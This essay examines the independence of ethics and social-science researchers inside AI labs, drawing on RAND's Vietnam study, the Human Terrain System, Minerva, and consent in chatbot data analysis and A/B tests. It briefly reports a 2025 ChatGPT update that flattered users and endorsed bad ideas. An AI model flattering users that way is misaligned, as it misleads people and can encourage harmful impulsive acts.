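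An AI lab rarely cancels research in public, so outsiders have to guess from its publications which questions it avoids. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The companies' safety work was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

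They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for topics where a model already in use could do serious harm. The table gives their counts, adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. The last two columns divide those counts by total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers after the same adjustment) because the universities published more than twice as much.

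| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
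| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, the companies wrote twice as much as the universities about accuracy, which every customer wants, and about a third as much about misinformation. That is roughly what one would expect if the companies chose topics to suit their business interests. But the companies also have plenty to lose on persuasion and copyright, and their share of papers on those topics was about the same as the universities'. The counts for these two topics are small, so they are weak evidence.

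Universities neglected most of these subjects too. Together, the high-risk topics accounted for 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers, a gap too small to blame mainly on employers. Strauss and colleagues offer a second explanation, that many people in the field care most about catastrophes that future models might cause. A researcher with that priority will neglect today's medical chatbots without any pressure from management.

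The counts also cover only published research. They include no paper on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots, and OpenAI's trial on loneliness with the MIT Media Lab appeared just as the sample closed. Before then, either nobody at the companies had studied the question or somebody had and the results weren't published. The tools a lab builds can also limit what its researchers study. Clio, Anthropic's system for sorting conversations by topic, covered people who use the company's app but not businesses that build Claude into their own products.

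David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, says that a philosopher may want to ask the big questions, but that inside a large technology company the "problem space is delimited" (quoted in *To Land a Job in AI, Try Reading Kant*, WIRED, 2026).

Taken literally, this is true of nearly everyone who does research for money, including Camelot's sociologists and any professor with a grant. The charge is serious only if the company's limits exclude questions whose answers would hurt the company. Some very big questions are clearly within the limits. Google DeepMind hired a philosopher to work on machine consciousness. Anthropic employed Joe Carlsmith even though he wrote, in the essay announcing his move there, that the kind of technology the company builds has a significant chance of destroying humanity's future.

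Leslie has a better case on smaller questions, since no well-known lab ethicist studies how their own company decides to release a product, what it tells customers, or whom it sells to. A lab can easily tolerate an employee who thinks AI in general might be catastrophic, since its executives often say so themselves. It would be much harder for a lab to tolerate a paper arguing that a particular product should not have gone on sale last month.

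### Freedom of findings

Sometimes an organization lets its researchers reach any conclusion and then rewards the one it wanted. This happened with RAND's study of Viet Cong motivation and morale, which ran from late 1964 to the end of 1968. RAND staff and their Vietnamese interviewers conducted 2,371 interviews, mostly with prisoners and defectors, and produced more than 60,000 pages.

Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who did the first round of interviews, described the guerrillas as disciplined men who believed in their cause and had real grievances against the government in Saigon. Leon Goure, a RAND analyst, then took over the project and read the interviews much more hopefully. He reported that bombing and shelling were wearing down the guerrillas' morale, and that villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing fire. If he was right, more firepower would bring the enemy closer to collapse.

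Goure's briefings delighted senior officials, including McNamara, who had the project's budget increased. The Air Force, RAND's oldest and most important client, now had testimony from the enemy that air power worked. Several of Goure's colleagues objected that he was selecting quotations that suited him and drawing conclusions the interviews could not support. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the transcripts and concluded nearly the opposite, that the United States was unlikely to break these people by force. RAND eventually took the project away from Goure, but by then his briefings had been circulating for years.

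Nobody had to order Goure to be optimistic, and he seems to have believed what he wrote. RAND didn't stop Zasloff, Donnell or Kellen from reaching gloomier conclusions, but their unwelcome work got less money and a smaller audience than his. To an outsider, this looks like a successful research program with a few dissenters.

A lab could also favor one conclusion without asking anyone to change their findings. Suppose two teams disagree about whether people are becoming dependent on a chatbot, and executives give the more reassuring team extra staff and computing power. Within a year, that team's conclusion will rest on more data, and most of the company will have heard it.

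It helped at RAND that a second analyst, Kellen, could read the same transcripts. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do the same with AI products. The companies hold the reports of failures and the records of what people ask and how the models respond. Universities that want to collaborate often need company approval to publish. A skeptic inside the lab may therefore be the only person able to check the evidence as Kellen did.

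### Freedom to publish

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru is the best-known quarrel of this kind in the AI industry. In 2020 Gebru, a computer scientist, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They and several co-authors, some at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, including the energy they consume, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google had already put a language model into its search engine.

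Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and offered to discuss a date for leaving if the company would not meet her conditions. Google replied in early December that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had sent it for approval a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks.

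Those criticisms may have been fair, but journal reviewers who had them would ordinarily ask for changes. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra check on papers about "sensitive topics" earlier in the year, and that managers had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files, so the team had lost both its leaders. The paper still came out in March, because a conference had accepted it and the outside authors did not need Google's permission.

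The conflict at OpenAI was quieter. Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied AI's effects on the economy, left the company in September 2025. In a farewell message, he told colleagues of a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to a WIRED report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* reports that WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. Cunningham moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

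OpenAI replied that its economists do rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits, and that it had widened the scope of their research since hiring a chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he said that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, it should also build solutions, not only publish research on the problems. That is a sensible position for an executive, but it could mean that the economists have to hold a paper about job losses until another department has a remedy to announce with it. Most of the accusations come from unnamed sources, so they are good evidence of a quarrel but weaker evidence of what OpenAI withheld.

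OpenAI had argued about publishing before. Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. He said that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up his team and moving its economic researchers under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. It also reported that Sam Altman had once berated Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company.

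All these disputes concern publication review, the rule that staff need the company's approval before they release a paper. Labs have good reasons for this rule, since a paper might expose users' private conversations, give attackers a method, reveal a trade secret or be wrong. But the people who check for these problems can usually also block a paper because it is embarrassing, and they seldom have to explain their reason publicly.

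Review also affects work that nobody has started. A researcher who expects the company to reject a paper is unlikely to spend months writing it. She picks something else, so there is no rejected manuscript for a journalist to find. A lab could limit the damage by writing down the permitted grounds for refusal, setting a deadline, and giving the final decision to somebody with no responsibility for sales. Brundage helped write such a policy, and his experience suggests that a written policy isn't enough.

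Labs can also publish less for reasons unrelated to ethics. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company may be withholding papers from competitors, and add that DeepMind now builds products as well as doing research. An inconvenient paper on users' welfare might then go unpublished along with dozens of papers on model design, and its author would struggle to show that anyone had singled it out.

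### Salary and stock

Rex Hopper, a sociologist at Brooklyn College, took a year's leave to work at SORO and then gave up his professorship to direct Project Camelot. McNamara canceled the project within months, though Hopper had done nothing to displease the Army. His case shows that embedded researchers can lose their income for reasons unrelated to their research.

A salary puts pressure on a researcher mainly through the threat of losing it, since the monthly payment doesn't depend on the findings as long as the job continues. The pressure therefore depends on how hard the income would be to replace, which is easiest for a philosopher who has kept a university post. Companies were also competing to hire philosophers in 2026, which gave those already inside some freedom to challenge their employers. If the hiring stopped, they would have less of that freedom under the same contracts.

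Company stock works differently, because its value depends on how well the company does. If a researcher with $2 million in shares publishes a finding that reduces the company's value by 1 percent, she loses $20,000 even if her managers are delighted with the paper. Most ethics papers will never move a share price that much, so this direct effect is probably small.

The conditions on the stock are likely to matter more. Companies usually hand it over in installments, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. If she hasn't yet received half of the $2 million, resigning costs her $1 million on top of her salary. While the company is private, she may also be able to sell her stock only when the company arranges a sale. Until 2024, some people leaving OpenAI risked losing stock they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. These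 conditions give an employee strong reasons to delay confronting the company.

Stock can also make employees more independent once they have sold it. Somebody with several million dollars in the bank can quit over a principle more easily than an assistant professor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed papers in October to sell shares to the public, so this could soon apply to more of its employees. Employees of a newly listed company can generally sell their shares on the open market after an initial waiting period. A lab that wanted its ethicists to be independent could pay them entirely in cash, or let them sell their shares on a fixed schedule whether or not they stay.

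### Putting distance between researcher and sponsor

If the pressure comes from the employer, an obvious remedy is for someone else to employ the researcher. Robert Gates tried this with the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's grant program for social science, which paid the researcher's university rather than the researcher. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020) recounts that Gates promised "complete openness and rigid adherence to academic freedom and integrity" and said he also wanted opinions critical of the department.

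In 2008 the AAA asked the government to send the money through the NSF or another civilian agency because it doubted that the Pentagon could run proper peer review. The Pentagon and the NSF funded 18 grants together in 2010 but then gave up because, according to the National Academies, their ways of awarding and managing grants were too hard to combine.

A civilian agency would not have been free of politics either. According to SSRC's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research*, many of the physical scientists who shaped the NSF feared that an active social science program would provoke Congress and endanger funding for the natural sciences. Sending grants through the NSF would have put the money under different officials with their own reasons to avoid controversy.

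In the system the Pentagon ran by itself, its research managers and policy officials drew up a list of broad topics, though scholars could propose others. In 2018 the Pentagon received 192 short proposals and 52 full ones. Panels of four or five people usually judged the full proposals. The panels typically included some outside academics and at least one Pentagon employee, and they considered scientific merit before usefulness to policy. Senior defense officials then decided what to fund. The only written parts of the procedure were those in the grant announcements.

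The National Academies concluded that Minerva grantees could pursue the questions they considered important. That is an achievement, although scholars whose questions did not interest the Pentagon would mostly not have applied. Once funded, a Minerva researcher had much more freedom than a member of a Human Terrain Team. She could publish, she kept her university job, and at worst she could lose her next grant over an unwelcome finding.

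The program had much less protection. The Army's research office stopped supporting new grants from October 2018. The administration then proposed closing Minerva in its 2021 budget, as part of Defense Secretary Mark Esper's review to find savings, according to *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program* by COSSA, a Washington group that lobbies for social science. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reported critics' view that the program had never quite achieved what it promised. Minerva survived that time, with a budget of about $20 million a year.

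In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its entire social science portfolio. The announcement, reprinted in the advocacy group STARRS's *DOW Woke Agenda*, said that ending 91 studies would save more than $30 million in the first year. It named ten of the studies, on subjects such as climate, migration and conspiracy theories. A report in *Science*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, said that the cuts included all of Minerva and that the program's website had gone offline. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) says only that the Pentagon "slashed" its funding, but people who lost grants describe a complete closure.

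One of them was the philosopher Nicholas Evans, who is not the Evans who served in the Human Terrain System. In *Save the Minerva Research Initiative* (2025), he writes that the Pentagon ended three of his team's projects, including an Army-funded one on how predictions about AI influence defense policy. Officials told the team that the work no longer served the agency's priorities. He argues that the closure may have violated Congress's authorization, though he had an obvious interest in saving the program. Evans was still chair of his department after losing the projects, whereas Hopper had resigned his professorship when Camelot collapsed.

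The trouble seems to have arisen because the new leadership did not want research of that kind, whatever he concluded. Peer review keeps a good proposal from losing to one from a better-connected applicant, and tenure protects the professor who wrote it, but neither protects a program that a new defense secretary considers a waste of money.

Outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without the lab's cooperation, which is the main reason for the 2026 proposals to put outside evaluators inside labs. These evaluators would work on the company's premises, or at least inside its computer systems, but would report to and be paid by another organization. By October, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was discussing a "quest for embedded evaluators." In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included evaluators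 inside labs, mandatory risk assessments, and outside testing.

An outside salary frees an evaluator from two of the pressures on lab staff, whose pay and savings depend on the company. It does not determine what the evaluator may look at or publish. A lab that can choose the evaluators, limit them to certain models, or edit their reports keeps most of the control it has over its own employees. It would also matter a great deal whether the lab invited the evaluator or was legally required to accept one, because a company can decline to renew an invitation after a harsh report.

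A law would make that harder, but the labs are trying to influence its contents. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. Anyone who wants independent evaluators should read the clauses on access, publication and dismissal before the list of things to evaluate.

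Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a lab and say so. In the same discussion of Anthropic, Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing with its conclusion that the risk was low. That is encouraging, but because METR accepted the conclusion, the case does not test whether the arrangement would work when a reviewer has worse news for the lab.

Researchers can also work for a lab part-time or study it from outside. OpenAI's "economists in residence" keep their university posts and join its research team part-time to lead their own work. They depend less on OpenAI for income than its staff do, though they still need its data. Strauss and colleagues propose keeping researchers outside and requiring labs to send them information about models in use. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality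 agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff job at a lab | Close access while the job lasts | The lab |
| Part-time residency with a university post | Most of the researcher's income | The lab, by withdrawing access |
| University grant, as under Minerva | Findings, publication and the university job | The sponsor, by canceling the grant or the program |
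| Evaluator whom the lab invites | Pay, and publication if the contract allows it | The lab, by ending the invitation |
| Evaluator whom the law requires | Pay, and access if the law guarantees it | Congress, or an agency that stops paying or enforcing |
| Required data access for outsiders | Choice of question, within the data supplied | Congress or the regulator |

The last two arrangements would be the hardest for a lab to end by itself, but a change of government could end them as quickly as it ended Minerva. Even then, the public would probably find out. The Pentagon announced that it was closing 91 studies, and the researchers who lost their grants were free to complain in the press. A lab that drops a question one of its ethicists wanted to ask doesn't have to announce it, and the ethicist may need permission to mention it.

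## Consent of the people studied

Informed consent is agreement to be studied, given freely by someone who knows who is asking, why, and how the researcher will use the information. An anthropologist who wants to interview a farmer has to tell him who she is, who pays her, and what could go wrong (disclosure), in words he can follow (understanding). He must be free to refuse without suffering for it (voluntariness), and to change his mind later and take back what he told her (the right to withdraw).

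Even then, the farmer has agreed only to the study she described. If she later hands her notes to the tax office, that is secondary use, which means using information for a purpose other than the one he gave it for. Secondary use is not always wrong. Hospitals often study old patient records, and few patients would object. But handing over the notes needs some justification other than the farmer's agreement to the interview.

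### A Human Terrain interview

In 2008 a Human Terrain Team went with a brigade commander and his bodyguards to an electrical plant in Bayji, north of Baghdad. The team wanted to learn about the Sons of Iraq, a security force that had grown out of a tribal revolt against al-Qaeda. Sims writes that some of the team went into a small side office to interview plant officials. The research manager, on his first assignment among Iraqis, realized that the room was too cramped to use his rifle, so he undid the catch on his pistol. The officials looked stunned. Under Saddam Hussein, secret police intelligence officers had carried pistols as a mark of status.

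The research manager saw his mistake, but the setting would have been poor for consent even if he had left the pistol alone. The officials knew that their visitors came with the US Army. They could not easily tell a researcher from an intelligence officer, since either might carry a gun. Anyone who declined to talk was refusing people who had arrived with the brigade commander and an armed escort. Once the team's notes reached the brigade staff, officials could not withdraw answers they regretted.

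Nicholas Krohley, a team social scientist in eastern Baghdad, did some of his interviews during house searches. In the summer of 2008, Iraqi police were going door to door to confiscate rifles under a new law. While they searched, he could talk to the household for about ten minutes, and he might do this 30 or 40 times in a day. At first he often spent the time listening to complaints about the electricity supply or explaining who he was, which he felt amounted to public relations for the Army. Disclosing who he was also left him less time for research. He then switched to prepared questions about the neighborhood.

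Krohley never asked these people for their names, and his colleagues sent him notes with headings such as "Source Number 1". This protected confidentiality well by limiting who could connect a statement to the person who made it, but it did not secure consent, because a man whose house the police are searching cannot freely refuse to talk. In Afghanistan, another social scientist had to interview the family of a policeman who had shot an American soldier at point-blank range the day before, and it is hard to imagine that the family felt free to refuse.

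### Information and intelligence

McFate, the anthropologist who helped found HTS, told recruits that the teams gathered information about the population and did not collect intelligence for lethal targeting. This affected what interviewers could honestly promise when they asked for consent. If their notes would only help officers understand why a district was angry, they could say so. But some who requested the teams expected more. In a 2007 request that Sims reprints, the US-led task force in Afghanistan argued that HTS could "identify Al Qaida Associated Militants leaders" living among the population.

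Former team members gave Sims different accounts of what counted as collecting intelligence. One said that everything in the world is intelligence, "depending on who analyzes it". Another said that her level of the program gathered information but did not collect it. Sims compares this distinction to firewood, where a collector chops down a tree and a gatherer picks up fallen branches. The distinction describes how much effort the researcher made, but an army can use the information in the same ways in either case.

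During training, one class discussed whether to warn soldiers about a hidden bomb if doing so would endanger the source. Some of the social scientists said they would stay impartial and keep quiet, which horrified classmates who expected to deploy with them. A researcher who would report the bomb, as most people would want, should tell people so before the interview starts, just as therapists tell new patients that they will break confidentiality if someone's life is at risk. A promise of confidentiality that leaves out this exception is misleading, however good the reason for breaking it.

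Practice varied widely. Jennifer Clark, a social scientist in Iraq, went over the mission's aims every night with the special operations unit she worked with, and refused to help it identify insurgents. She later joined the program's management to strengthen its ethics, and told Sims that "plenty of teams" had gone "to the dark side". Sims found few signs of this, though he suspects that people were reluctant to admit it. In Afghanistan, one social scientist's ordinary questions kept turning up news of Taliban movements. The social scientist admitted passing this news to the military "very quietly" and taking down contact details when no intelligence officer was nearby.

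In 2011 the program declared in writing that it was an intelligence asset. MIPB's *HTS Director's Message*, published in an Army intelligence bulletin's special issue on the program, describes the staff's efforts to strengthen collaboration with the intelligence community, among others. From then on, a team member who told villagers that she had nothing to do with intelligence would have been telling them something false, whatever she did with her own notes.

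### The case against consent in a war zone, and the replies

In October 2007, eight months after the first team arrived in Afghanistan, the American Anthropological Association's commission argued that consent depends on the circumstances as well as on the researcher's intentions. People may expect trouble if they refuse a request from someone who is armed or arrives with soldiers, even if the researcher would never cause any. The commission also doubted that a team member could disclose the risks, since she might not know who would read her notes or what they would do with them. It concluded that nobody could do fieldwork for HTS without violating the association's code of ethics, and the AAA's board included consent among its reasons for condemning the program.

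The same reasoning led the commission to its harshest advice, which concerned compartmented projects. A researcher who can't see the final use of her work can't describe it to the people she studies, so they can't consent to it. The commission told anthropologists to explain this to any sponsor who proposed secret research on unwitting people, and then to refuse. It also warned that an anthropologist who lived in a village years ago as an academic, and now uses what she learned there to advise the Army, risks betraying the terms on which people spoke to her.

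CounterPunch (2010) calls the problems of consent and harm "insurmountable" for anthropologists in HTS. Pierce and Kerr (2012) complain that most attempts to assess the program objectively relied on people with no direct experience of it, and the commission conceded that it had not studied HTS carefully. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the teams' daily work. It weakens the argument about armed escorts less, because anyone could make that argument from the program's design, and former members' accounts of pistols and house searches later confirmed it.

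McFate replied that researchers in the field could identify themselves, ask permission, code their notes and keep names from commanders, except those of public figures the commander already knew. Some people clearly wanted to talk. The man who shouted about the wheat field in Babaji did so before anyone asked him a question. One social scientist lived with a special forces team in a house on a main road in Afghanistan, and villagers knocked on the door every day.

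Those conversations were voluntary, but agreeing to talk did not settle how the information would be used. A man who complains about his crops presumably wants the complaint to reach somebody who can help, but he may not want it on a classified network. Robert Albro, a member of the commission, told Sims that once a team's data was on such a network, others could use it for any purpose and the person who collected it would have no say. Someone on the military side answered that academics also underestimate how many people can obtain their notes, for example through the Freedom of Information Act. That is a fair criticism of universities, but the people who request such records seldom have military power over the person who spoke.

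Defenders also argued that the work reduced harm. The American command in Iraq asked for more teams in 2007 partly because it expected them to reduce casualties among both soldiers and Iraqis. If they did, a district might have been better off with flawed interviews than with none. Similarly, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking. But that treatment is for the patient's own benefit, whereas an Iraqi who talked to a team might have taken a risk for the safety of soldiers or neighbors.

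Leaving out names did not remove the risk either. Krohley observed that insurgents fired many of their mortars from areas full of displaced people, where neighbors did not know each other and a truck could come and go unnoticed. This analysis named no one. The US Army would not fire into a camp of displaced people, but an army with fewer scruples could have used the analysis against an entire camp.

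Krohley openly called himself and his colleagues "paid servants of the U.S. Army, there to help win a war", and was comfortable that his work had been ethical. His defense is the most persuasive of those offered, because it is based on what he declined to write down and doesn't require us to believe that householders were free to refuse him.

### What US research rules cover

The main US regulation on research with human subjects is the Common Rule, which federal agencies apply to studies they conduct or pay for. It generally requires informed consent and approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks before a study begins. The version in force during the wars exempted interviews unless the notes identified people and disclosure could damage them legally, financially or in reputation. Death was not among the listed harms, which were the kind an American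 answering a survey might face.

HTS managers relied on the exemption for interviews. Sims reports that they asked Army lawyers to confirm it in 2007 and kept asking every quarter for two years until they got an answer. The Army's research protection office reviewed the program in 2010 and at first agreed that the exemption applied. By November 2013 HTS was participating fully in the Army's review system, though one social scientist said the form took two minutes to fill out.

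The dispute was over whether HTS did research, which the office had authority over, or intelligence, which it did not. The program's leaders told anthropologists that the work was not intelligence, but argued to reviewers that most of its fieldwork was not research as the regulation defined it. An anthropologist who knew the program told Sims of "a fair amount of shenanigans" to keep the program away from review boards.

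Private companies can also say that their studies are not research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and an AI lab can say that it is studying its users to improve a product instead. Usually it doesn't need to, because the rule doesn't cover studies that a company funds itself. The Food and Drug Administration still regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people whoever pays for it, and a university that joins a study may insist on its own review. The Federal Trade Commission can also punish a company for breaking its privacy promises. But no general federal law requires a lab to get informed consent, as researchers define it, before it studies how people use a chatbot.

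### Users whose conversations are analyzed

Labs rely on terms of service and privacy policies instead. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose whether it could train new models on their chats, with the setting on by default. If users agreed, it could keep their chats for up to five years. If they declined, it normally removed any chats they deleted from its systems within about 30 days. OpenAI's consumer terms also allowed training unless the user turned it off. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. These settings applied to training, and the privacy policies separately let both companies analyze what people wrote to improve their services and do research.

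Clio is Anthropic's tool for studying large numbers of chats. A model reads each conversation and writes a summary that should leave out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Researchers see a group only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts, and another automatic check looks for any private details that remain. When Anthropic suspects abuse, it can also trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. In 2024 it used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, and removed them.

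Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she doesn't want to be alive and has started making plans. She accepted the terms of service months earlier, probably without reading them. ChatGPT answers her, and software may also classify what she wrote. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and changed its default model. It said the changed model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about several kinds of distress.

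| Condition | In her case | What aggregation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Weak: the policy mentions research only in general terms | Nothing, because she still hasn't heard about the count |
| Understanding | Probably fails, since few people read the policy | Nothing, though less depends on it |
| Voluntariness | Mostly holds: she can close the app, but may have nobody else to tell | Nothing |
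| Right to withdraw | She can delete the chat but cannot leave a published percentage | Makes withdrawal impossible, and also less necessary |

Aggregation therefore does not fix the flaws in her consent, but it does reduce the chance that anyone will learn what she said, which may matter more to her. That protection has limits. OpenAI said in 2025 that its staff may review chats in which someone seems to be planning to hurt another person, and may go to the police. Most people would accept this exception, as with the bomb in the HTS class, but few users will think of it when they start typing. Deleting a chat may not erase it right away either. For several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

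The company's best defense is that asking for her consent would have been worse than not asking. Nobody should interrupt a suicidal person with a consent form. The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm people's rights or welfare. A board might well have approved this study. But at a university the board would make that decision, while a private lab can make it alone, about its own product and customers.

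### The Copenhagen enzyme

Removing a scientist's name does little to protect an unpublished idea they have confided, because the idea is the valuable part. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

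He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

If the denial is right, there was no secondary use. Two groups searching similar databases for similar things can easily find the same enzyme, so the resemblance alone proves very little. The Copenhagen team had agreed to let Claude help with its work, but presumably not to help Anthropic make a rival discovery, so the case would be serious if the team's chats had reached Anthropic's search by any route. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms permitted training on some users' chats, so an outsider would want to know which accounts the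 team used and which models the denial covers. Only the company has the records that could settle this, so scientists deciding what to tell a chatbot have to rely on its maker's account of what happens to their chats.

### Users in product experiments

An experiment changes what happens to users in a way that analyzing their existing conversations does not. In OpenAI's loneliness trial with the MIT Media Lab, participants signed up knowing they were in a study. For a companion study, the researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whose users had agreed only to the general terms. The two studies addressed closely related questions, but only the trial came close to meeting the usual standard of consent.

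Most experiments on users are A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. OpenAI ran one before it released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, without asking the users in the test whether they minded trying the new version first. Those who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. After the release, users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later acknowledged that such behavior could encourage people's doubts, anger or impulsive acts.

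Facebook had provoked the best-known argument about such tests a decade earlier. For a week in 2012, it showed 689,003 people fewer cheerful or fewer gloomy posts to learn whether moods spread. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook had collected the data. When the results appeared in 2014, the journal's editor expressed concern about consent but noted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule.

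There is a reasonable case for not requiring consent for most A/B tests. A company could give everyone the new version without asking, and a test exposes fewer people if that version turns out to be harmful. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that many people object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. Requiring signed consent to test the color of a button would be silly. The case is much weaker when a company tests how a chatbot talks to lonely or suicidal people, and the company could recruit volunteers for such a test, as OpenAI and MIT did.

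### Data workers and testers

Labs also pay people, often through contractors, to rate answers, write examples and label harmful text. Accepting this work is not quite the same as agreeing to be studied. A worker who marks one answer as better than another is supplying data about the model. But if the company compares how men and women rate the same joke, the workers become research subjects, and they may not know it.

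Voluntariness is the hardest condition to judge here. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture for a safety filter that OpenAI was building. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some said the work had traumatized them. They could quit, but only by giving up wages they needed. OpenAI could have improved their consent by ensuring that they saw realistic examples before accepting the job and could move to other work without losing pay. Withdrawal is also limited, because a worker who leaves can't remove her labels from a model already trained on them.

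Contractors often disclose too little to workers. They use code names for projects and do not always name the client. Outside experts whom a lab hires to attack a model and find its faults are usually better off, because they know the company and the purpose, and many have other income. They still need to know what the lab will do with their methods and whether they can publish them.

### Employees studied by colleagues

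An employee surveyed by a colleague may wonder what happens if she ignores the survey, or if her manager sees her answers. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how Claude was changing their work, and interviewed 53. The company acknowledged that the answers were not anonymous, so people may have made the effects sound better than they were. Weak protection for respondents also makes the findings harder to trust.

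A much smaller company offers a better model of how to ask for consent. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at an AI startup that had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was both the company's AI governance officer, responsible for preparing it for European AI law, and a researcher studying the process. In November 2025, eight colleagues, mostly engineers, spent 90 minutes turning 14 legal requirements into practical tasks.

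Three days beforehand, participants received a sheet explaining that the workshop had both an operational and a research purpose. The company treated the session as paid work, but participants could decide separately whether to let the researchers use their data. They also learned that Jarvers held both roles and that refusing would not affect their jobs or performance reviews. He could not promise anonymity in so small a group, but he promised to report only combined results and not to show the employer individual survey answers.

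The researchers also limited Jarvers's control over the study. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took her own notes. Papakyriakopoulos, who had no connection to the company, met Jarvers every week to question his interpretations. The company read the manuscript only to check for commercial secrets and could not change the findings. Seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and money, so they were at least willing to complain.

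Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos admit that people may answer a colleague differently from a stranger. They also say that the research did not conflict with the company's interests, which made it fairly easy for management to keep its promises. A lab could already copy the whole procedure, but a workshop on whether the company had released its last model too soon would be a harder test. Employees would have to decide whether to believe that refusing, or answering frankly, would not hurt them.

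## Influence on decisions

A researcher may have no influence on decisions even if she is free to reach her own conclusions and has the full consent of everyone she studies. Influence is the power to bring about a decision that the organization would not otherwise have made. Judging it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice. For example, if a lab releases a model a month late after its ethicist writes a memo raising concerns, the memo influenced the release date only if the model would otherwise have come out on time, whether or not the chief executive thanked the ethicist for it.

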